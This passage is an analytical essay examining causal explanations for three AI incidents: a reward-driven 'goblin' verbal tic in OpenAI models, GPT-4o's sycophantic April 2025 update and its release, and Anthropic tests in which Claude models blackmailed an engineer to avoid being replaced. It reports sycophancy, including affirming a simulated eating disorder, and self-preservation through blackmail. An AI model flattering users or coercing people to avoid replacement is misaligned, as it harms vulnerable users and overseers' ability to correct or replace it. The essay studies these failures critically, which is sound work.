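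The retirement of the Nerdy personality in mid-March helps to settle this. The same people could still use ChatGPT and bring up fantasy games, yet mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. Mentions might not have dropped, so the retirement tested the link between the personality and the goblins, although a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial with a control group. If OpenAI didn't change the model's weights during those weeks, the change was in the prompt. In that case, the drop shows that the prompt brought out the habit, but not how the model acquired it.

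### What the reward audit compared

OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

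That percentage is the share of datasets in which the reward favored creatures, not a measure of how strongly it favored them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, which affects how easily chance could explain the result. Sixteen datasets out of 21 would make 76.2%, and a reward with no preference would reach at least that percentage about once in 75 tries. In an audit of dozens of reward signals, one could easily score that high by chance. But 160 out of 210 is also 76.2%, and chance would almost never produce that. OpenAI also already had reason to suspect the signal that stood out, which makes a coincidence less likely.

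The comparison could have shown that the reward didn't favor outputs with creatures, so the finding that they scored higher has been tested. But an answer that mentions a goblin probably also has more jokes and metaphors than an answer to the same task that doesn't. The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage those, so they could explain the higher score. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the word by replacing "goblin" with "fault" in an answer, changing nothing else, and scoring it again. It doesn't report having done this.

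The model would pick up the habit either way, because training reinforces the whole answer, including the goblins. The distinction matters more for the remedy. If the reward favoured playful metaphors in general, and a developer filtered out the goblins but kept the reward, the model might soon start overusing another word.

That the reward caused the model's behaviour is still an inference. It is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, and the audit makes it much more credible than simply saying that training encouraged goblins. To test it, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without the Nerdy reward and count the mentions of goblins in each version's output.

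### The internet trend as a rival explanation

OpenAI argued against another possible explanation, that people were writing about goblins more online and the models had picked this up in pretraining. It reasoned that in that case mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT, instead of clustering in the part it had trained to be playful and nerdy.

In the blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea calls this argument "reasonable but not enough", because internet culture still provides the vocabulary. This is a good objection. Nerdy parts of the internet may well mention goblins more often than the rest, and a prompt that asks for a nerdy mentor could bring out that way of writing and produce the same clustering without any reward.

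Programmers have been writing this way for a long time. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an early Unix manual that describes a gnome deep in the system collecting the characters a user types.

Elsewhere in its post, OpenAI has better evidence against the internet trend as an explanation. It found that mentions of goblins and gremlins increased over the course of training. If this was during reinforcement learning, as the context suggests, pretraining was already over, so new mentions of goblins on the internet can't explain the increase. The trend could still explain, through pretraining, why the model had goblins available as a metaphor. A causal tree could then include both the trend, as a cause of the model having the metaphor, and the reward, as a cause of the model using it more often.

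*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several other explanations that outsiders proposed before OpenAI published its own. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of the people rating answers had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Another person suspected that heavy training on code was the cause, since engineers like to call mysterious faults "cursed". LM Arena, a site that serves many companies' models, plotted data from its own traffic to show that the habit was real, and said it had not told GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning gremlins.

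The post also reports a small experiment in which several GPT models were asked short questions, ten times each. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, while GPT-5.5 chose "garden" nine times and never "goblin". GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins when asked to talk about fantasy and adventure. The post takes this as evidence against the goblins being an artefact of training on human ratings, because such an artefact should have appeared in these answers. It leans slightly towards explaining them as a habit that coding personas bring out.

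A comparison is evidence against a proposed cause only if that cause would have produced a different result. Users were mostly seeing goblin metaphors in longer answers, and a reward for playful explanations wouldn't necessarily change a one-word reply. A commenter below the post links to OpenAI's explanation and concludes that Alexander appears to have been right. That conclusion may be too strong, because OpenAI doesn't mention human raters.

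### How the habit could spread

To find out why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI compared mention rates over training with and without it. Both rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so it said the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred to responses without it.

This comparison would have counted against transfer if mentions had stayed flat without the prompt. But the two rates would also rise together if some other part of training encouraged creature mentions everywhere. OpenAI's audit makes that less likely, because no other reward stood out in the same way, but doesn't rule it out, so the link is still an inference.

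A narrow reward may well be able to affect behaviour far outside its intended setting, but OpenAI's goblins support that claim less firmly than some readers have assumed. The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* (2026) presents the episode as production evidence for the claim, and describes the effect as part of the mechanism behind old warnings about a machine told to make paperclips. The post says the Nerdy reward favoured creature words over "equivalent alternatives", but OpenAI compared answers to the same task, which is a looser standard.

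OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one round of training to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often in later outputs.
4. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the tic more readily still.

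The fourth step matters most. A reward attached to the Nerdy prompt applies only when that prompt is present, but a fine-tuning example that contains goblins can teach the habit wherever developers use that example, even after the reward that produced it is gone.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It doesn't report how many examples there were, how many came from earlier models, or how often ordinary text of the same kind mentions goblins. The loop is plausible, and the data contained the examples it would need, but nobody has shown how much it contributed.

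Goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality, but this may not be further support. OpenAI had begun training the model before it found the cause, and it doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the reward could have caused the rise directly, without the fine-tuning examples.

### What OpenAI leaves unexplained

OpenAI calls the reward the root cause, but someone designed the reward, and it was not supposed to favour goblins. The company says only that it rewarded them "unknowingly". It doesn't say what produced the scores, which could have been people, a model trained on people's ratings, or a model following written criteria. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't confirm this.

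The next question depends on how the answers were scored. If people scored them, an investigator could ask what instructions they had. If a model applied written criteria, the investigator could read the criteria and check whether phrases about playfulness and strangeness, like those in the Nerdy prompt, raised the scores of answers that mentioned creatures.

Press coverage sometimes stopped even earlier. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* attributes the model's choice of this category of words to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning would have strengthened mentions of wizards just as readily if they had scored well. It explains how a preference in the reward reaches the model, but not why goblins scored well.

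When OpenAI measured the 175% rise in November, it already knew that rewards could spoil a model's manner, because it had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o that spring. It says that the prevalence of goblins "did not look especially alarming" at the time, which is a reasonable view of a rare and mostly charming word, and a company can't investigate every quirk. But OpenAI later traced the word to the Nerdy personality just by counting its uses under each personality. If Nerdy was already available in November, the same count might have revealed the connection months earlier. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone considered doing this, or how large a rise would have justified a search.

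Goblins were also unusually easy to count. As *the goblins are the paperclips* points out, this habit involved a single noun that anyone could search for, whereas a gradual change in how a model frames ambiguous questions would be much harder to spot. A threshold based on how alarming a habit looks will miss such changes.

OpenAI calls the timing of GPT-5.5 unfortunate. Training began before the company knew what caused the goblin habit, though apparently after it knew the habit existed. An investigator could ask whether an unexplained change in one model's behaviour affects the decision to start training the next, who makes that decision, and whether anyone first checks the fine-tuning data for known tics. The answers might suggest an easy remedy that would also work for other habits, but finding them would take schedules and interviews, which OpenAI's account doesn't include.

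### Whether removing the reward removed the goblins

OpenAI made fixes at several points in the causal chain, not only at the root cause as Ohno's formula would require. It retired the personality, removed the reward signal, filtered training data containing creature words, and added the instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5, which it had already trained. As a joke for people who liked the goblins, it also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Anyone can use the command to run the same tasks with and without the instruction and see how much difference it makes.

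Card's argument for acting at more than one point supports this approach, but making both changes at once makes it harder to tell which one worked. If the next model rarely mentions goblins, the filter alone might be responsible, or the removal of the reward alone. To test the reward's effect, OpenAI would have to train one version with the reward and one without, using the same data, and compare them.

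As of early October 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment by outsiders, which tested whether a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. The researchers had a small open model write thousands of answers containing the word "goblin", then fine-tuned copies of two small models on those answers. They used a single system prompt throughout each copy's training. One of these prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

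After training under the nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. Across three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training and in 0.4% when it didn't. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread much more to other prompts. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, and the other model did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

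These results seem to count against OpenAI's account, in which a habit rewarded under a distinctive personality spread beyond it. But Zhao and colleagues also tried training in two stages. They first taught the goblin habit with no added system prompt, then trained the same model on goblins again under one of the three prompts. The second stage raised the share of answers with goblins under the other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Because of what the model had learned earlier, training under one prompt did spread the habit to the others.

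OpenAI's models were probably closer to the two-stage case. They had been through extensive earlier training, and goblins may already have appeared in their ordinary answers. If developers reused goblin-filled outputs as examples without the Nerdy prompt, they would have taught the habit much as the researchers' first stage did. The experiment makes the spread more believable, but it also suggests that the reward may not have been enough without the right training history.

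The comparison has limits. Zhao and colleagues taught goblins by example, while OpenAI rewarded answers the model had produced itself. The Zhao team's one reinforcement learning experiment was about cheating on programming problems. A model trained under an expert programmer prompt cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt forbidding it. A rewarded habit can therefore carry over from one prompt to another, although an expert programmer prompt may be less distinctive than a nerdy mentor prompt.

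Zhao and colleagues also tried to limit the spread by penalising the model during fine-tuning whenever its answers without an added system prompt drifted from those of the original model. In the first of the two models trained as a helpful assistant, this cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A developer could use such a penalty to contain a habit without knowing which reward had caused it. However, the goblin experiments used no reward, so they did not test the link between OpenAI's reward and its goblins.

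## GPT-4o's flattery, a reward and a release decision

Months before the goblins appeared, OpenAI investigated a more serious change in ChatGPT's manner. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised and agreed with people excessively, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published explanations on 29 April and 2 May. The first traces the problem only as far as training, while the second gives more detail about the training and also addresses why the company released the model.

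### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other answers were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT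 wrote. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Three explanations in a week

Before either post appeared, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI blamed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes him as saying that the prompt had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an "antidote". The old prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Engineers could have checked this explanation quickly by running the updated model under both prompts, but neither post reports such a comparison. Even if the new prompt reduced the flattery, the old one might not have caused it, because an instruction can suppress a habit learned in training.

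OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, traced the cause to training. The company had adjusted the model's default personality, had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post took the chain of whys no further. It mentioned that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but did not explain what the update had changed about this or why nobody caught the problem before release. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

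Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account. The update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 1 point. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by half a point. The scores from each signal are the same in both cases, but the second weighting trains the model toward flattery.

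The table sets the two posts side by side as chains. The labels apply to the fullest answer OpenAI gave.

| Why? | 29 April | 2 May | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did ChatGPT become so flattering? | OpenAI had updated GPT-4o | The same answer | Tested |
| Why did the update have this effect? | Training gave too much weight to short-term feedback | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Inferred |
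| Why would user ratings encourage flattery? | No answer | Users sometimes favour agreeable responses | Inferred |
| Why did the separate changes look harmless? | No answer | They caused the problem in combination | Assumed |
| Why did the release tests miss it? | No answer | None of them specifically tracked sycophancy | Inferred |
| Why did testers' doubts not stop the release? | No answer | Users in a trial liked the model | Inferred |

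The first link counts as tested because people used ChatGPT before, during and after the update, so they could have noticed if the excess flattery had predated it or continued after its withdrawal. But OpenAI published no measurements of the flattery. Restoring the old version also reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which change was responsible.

OpenAI is tentative about the causes in training. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part", and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. The only test results it reports are that evaluations before release "generally looked good" and that trial users seemed to like the model. Both favoured the release, but OpenAI gives no numbers for either. The goblin investigation, by contrast, produced an audit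 of the reward.

The claim that the changes caused the flattery in combination has the least support. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it had no release evaluation for sycophancy, so a change could have looked beneficial while making the model more flattering. The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have caused most of the flattery by itself.

OpenAI may have been able to find out. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. If some versions lacked the new reward, the company could have measured sycophancy in all of them without further training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examined the ingredients and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. They state this more confidently than OpenAI did, and they don't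 describe the comparison behind it.

### Do people's ratings favour flattery?

OpenAI's explanation holds only if ratings favour agreeable answers and training on those ratings makes a model more agreeable. Outside researchers have studied both claims, though not with OpenAI's data.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) showed that AI assistants gave a text more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, but this did not establish the source of the behaviour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three public collections of ratings in which people had chosen between answers. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader had matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. Across 41,783 graded cases, the preferred answers were only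 slightly more agreeable than the rejected ones.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena: real users | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Part of even this small preference is harmless, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Cases where the user is wrong are more informative. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who is rating and what they are rating, so it is too broad to say that it does in general.

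Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but haven't tested, that this arrangement is especially risky because people with a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. The figures for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture, but the overall figures don't, since the paid workers in HH-RLHF preferred agreement more strongly than the Arena's users did.

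*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that, in real user feedback on Anthropic's Claude, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. Disempowerment is a different problem from flattery, and people who have such conversations may give more positive ratings in general. Still, a developer that treats a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer would reward some of these conversations.

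### Does training on ratings make a model flatter?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this increases sycophancy. In the idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

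Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. The share of agreeing answers rises to about 40% with β at 1, and to about 65% with β at 2. If corrections score higher instead, the same pressure reduces sycophancy. If the model never agrees with the false belief, the reward has nothing to amplify. A modest bias in the ratings can have a large effect, depending on how strongly the developer trains on it and how the model behaved beforehand.

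Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more likely on those questions and less likely on the others, so the bias in the reward predicted the direction of the change. However, they only selected among a model's answers and didn't retrain the model.

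Finding flattery in a finished model isn't enough to blame the reward, because a model can be sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) compared feedback on 100 poems from Openchat-3.5 and from Starling-LM, a version of Openchat-3.5 further trained by reinforcement learning. Starling-LM was clearly sycophantic, but only slightly more so than Openchat-3.5. The ratings used to train Starling-LM came from a language model, so this result is weak evidence about human raters.

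Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to the comparison OpenAI lacks, because they changed a reward and retrained a model. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge that scored its answers under written criteria. One set of criteria favoured a value such as supportiveness, and a matching set favoured its opposite. They did this for 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.88% of answers on average, against 36.93% for the models trained to favour the opposites. The rate was higher for the first group in all 20 pairs, and the gap grew as training went on.

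The link between reward and flattery has been tested in that small model, but the effect was only about 3 percentage points. The criteria came from an AI rather than from human ratings, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. OpenAI's users described a much larger change, so either the company's reward favored flattery much more strongly or something else contributed.

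In its first post, OpenAI had blamed *short-term* feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the timing of feedback matters. The researchers trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. The customers rated one assistant right after the conversation and the other after learning whether the purchase met their needs. Then 200 real people tried the assistants.

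| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

This supports OpenAI's general point that immediate approval can reward the wrong behaviour. But the assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims about products, which is a different failure from flattery. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the two scored similarly, at 0.700 and 0.667, and the original model scored 0.685.

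Waiting longer for feedback may not be enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in OpenAI's trial were more likely to come back daily to the flattering version. Returning the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and it still favoured flattery. The effect of OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction therefore depends heavily on how it measures satisfaction.

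### Why OpenAI released the model

The later post also covers how the update got through OpenAI's review, which starts a second branch of the analysis. The company had evaluated the model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and had run safety tests that mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Expert testers had spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product. No release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy, though OpenAI's written principles discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

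Some testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed these impressions against favourable test results and launched the model because trial users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding, but the next "why?" depends on which is closer to the truth. OpenAI needed a better test if nobody had identified the problem, but if a team had identified it and lost the argument, OpenAI also needed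 to give that team's findings more authority.

The trial was also poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The update had introduced a reward that was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users' ratings favoured flattery, the reward would encourage it and the flattery would then improve the trial results. Immediate approval can reveal very little, as in the shopping experiment, where people rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

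### Would one remedy have been enough?

The release decision belongs in the investigation because the harm investigators want to prevent, a flattering model reaching hundreds of millions of people, required both the training and the release. If the question is only why GPT-4o became sycophantic, the answer lies in its training, since no manager's decision changed the weights afterwards. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wrote that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem".

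If OpenAI had fixed only the reward, by leaving out the thumbs signal, the April update might have been less flattering. But the March version was already too flattering, and a reward that OpenAI introduced in April can't explain that. On 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI was about to restore, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

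OpenAI would also still have chosen among its candidate versions partly by asking which one users preferred. Shapira and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing the most popular of several candidates can favour flattery even without further training. OpenAI would have needed to measure sycophancy to know whether a new reward was better, and its release process wasn't doing that.

Fixing only the release test would probably have done more about the April update. A sycophancy evaluation with the power to block a launch could have stopped the model whatever had caused the flattery, much as Card's bar-code reader would stop a medication error whatever its cause. But the evaluation would need realistic conditions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short description of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points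 on average and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A test without such a description could pass a model that flatters people once it has information about them, so memory deserves more attention than the brief mention OpenAI gave it.

Blocking the launch would have left people with the March version. OpenAI later went back to that version rather than an older one, which would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, which they describe as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some users throughout that spring and summer. Their reporting shows that withdrawing the April update left a wider problem in place, which OpenAI addressed in August with GPT-5, a less validating model. It doesn't establish how many of the crises were caused by flattery.

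The release branch also raises the question of why user metrics counted for so much, which no change to the reward would answer. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success inside OpenAI. After the failure, the company promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. To show that the promise had changed its release decisions, OpenAI would need to identify a version that did well in A/B tests, failed the sycophancy test and was not released.

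## Claude's blackmail in tests and the claim that stories about evil AI caused it

OpenAI traced both the goblins and the flattery to rewards, which act late in training. Anthropic traced a more alarming behaviour in its Claude models to an earlier stage, pretraining. In tests the company ran in 2025, Claude often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. In May 2026, Anthropic attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil in a message on the social network X, and to gaps in its own safety training in a technical post.

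### A test with two ways out

In a fictional scenario, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a company's emails, which revealed that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the researchers left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. Anthropic had also written a system prompt telling Claude to think about how its choices would affect its goals in the long run, according to the company's original description of the test, quoted by Willison. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new model as more capable and as sharing its values.

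A larger study in June 2025 tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

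The researchers wrote the scenario, so one answer to "why did Claude blackmail the engineer?" is that they gave it a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret to use. This is a real cause, and a company using Claude could act on it by limiting which emails the model can read and send. But the models could have accepted their replacement, and Anthropic's two explanations address why they usually made a threat instead.

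### Two places to end the chain

In its message on X, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and as wanting to preserve itself, and that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Vermes quotes the message in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes more of it, including the next sentences, about the training that fixed the problem. A reader could easily take that training's success as evidence for the cause named just before it.

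Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post, considered three hypotheses:

- **Faulty safety training:** The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- **Spillover:** Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as the training that improves its capabilities.
- **A gap:** The safety training had not taught Claude how to behave in such scenarios, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

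Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in the test the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. Researchers at Anthropic now think this gap is "largely responsible" for the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also write that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction, much of which depicts badly behaved machines. This is a supporting guess in the technical post, but the message on X presented a similar influence as the original source of the behaviour. A shorter Anthropic post, *Teaching Claude why*, says that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that post-training failed to discourage it sufficiently, but doesn't say which text was responsible.

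The two explanations can both be true, because they describe different steps in one causal chain. Claude blackmailed the engineer because its safety training hadn't prepared it for the situation and it fell back on pretraining, where it had learned from stories that a threatened AI fights back. Which step matters more depends on what is being compared. The stories are a poor explanation of why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when later Claude models did not, since the later models presumably learned from such stories too.

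The remedy depends on which cause the analysis treats as the root. If it is the stories, Anthropic should filter them out of the pretraining data or add better ones. If it is the gap in safety training, Anthropic should extend that training to situations where the model acts on its own.

It also affects who seems responsible. Vermes objects that Anthropic is blaming "the sum output of humankind" when the company's whole purpose is to build technology that avoids this kind of trap. Lermen (2026), in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, similarly objects to what he calls "hyperstition", the idea that writing about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) helps bring it into existence. He argues that even if this is true, the company that trains on the text is responsible. Most of the writers had no idea that anyone would train an AI system on their stories.

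Asking one more "why?" would support Lermen. If stories about evil AI made Claude dangerous, the next question is why Anthropic trained on them without doing enough to counteract their effect, and the answer lies in the company's own decisions. If the analysis ended at the internet, it would leave those decisions out, and its conclusion would resemble the causes "of mutual convenience" that Peerally and colleagues found in hospital investigations. However, Anthropic did go on to describe what it had changed in its training. Lermen accepts that the company never explicitly blamed people for writing about dangerous AI, though he thinks many readers understood it that way.

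The Next Web (2026) called the influence of stories about evil AI, "on one reading", the simplest possible explanation for Claude's blackmail, since the model had learned a pattern from its training data and the pattern matched the test. The same kind of explanation would have worked just as well if Claude had accepted its replacement, because the internet also contains stories about loyal machines that accept their fate.

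### What Anthropic's experiments compared

A result from Kutasov and colleagues suggests that blackmail doesn't need any encouragement from reinforcement learning. An experimental model that had been through pretraining and some general fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning of its own, resorted to blackmail in over 60% of runs. The fine-tuning examples are an unlikely source of the blackmail because they were generic chats. They did come from a production reinforcement learning run, though, so they could in principle have passed on a habit, as OpenAI's goblin examples may have done.

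The researchers then gave smaller models reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. According to Anthropic's shorter post, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. If the safety training had been encouraging blackmail, the rate should have risen, so this counts against the faulty-training hypothesis. The June 2025 results also count against it to some extent, because an error in Anthropic's rewards wouldn't explain why Google's model blackmailed just as often.

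The case against spillover is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues say the falling rate rules out both hypotheses, but these runs used only training environments that target harmlessness. They left out the other training that spillover would come from, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Elsewhere in the post, Kutasov and colleagues recommend training with and without a suspected environment and comparing the results. Doing this with the capability training would show whether it had added to the existing blackmail.

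In another experiment, which changed only the AI's name, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under a randomly chosen name than as "Claude", though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had associated good conduct with the character of Claude, and that the model relied more on its pretraining under another name. The result is consistent with a gap in the safety training, but it doesn't show which pretraining text shaped the model's behaviour under other names.

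The scenario was about sabotaging cancer research, although the essay *Rousseau with GPUs* describes the result as a finding about blackmail. The size of the effect could be different for blackmail.

The experiment closest to the claim about fiction used stories about well-behaved AI. A language model wrote them after reading Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one), then fine-tuned it on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

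The stories must have made a difference, but it isn't clear what about them mattered. The comparison model was trained on no extra stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good AI characters from the effect of more fiction about good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they are still uncertain what such stories need to contain. They could find out more by training another model on equally long stories about honest people, with no AI in them.

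Other experiments used other kinds of training. Most of the rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| What Anthropic added to training | What the rate measures | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar scenarios | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
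| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories about good AI | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The difference between 15% and 3% surprised the researchers. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the better set it usually discussed its values instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. The researchers produced these answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, which they removed before training. In the best instructions, they asked for openness, respect for rules and deference to people, so the model may have learned those attitudes from the examples as well as the habit of giving reasons.

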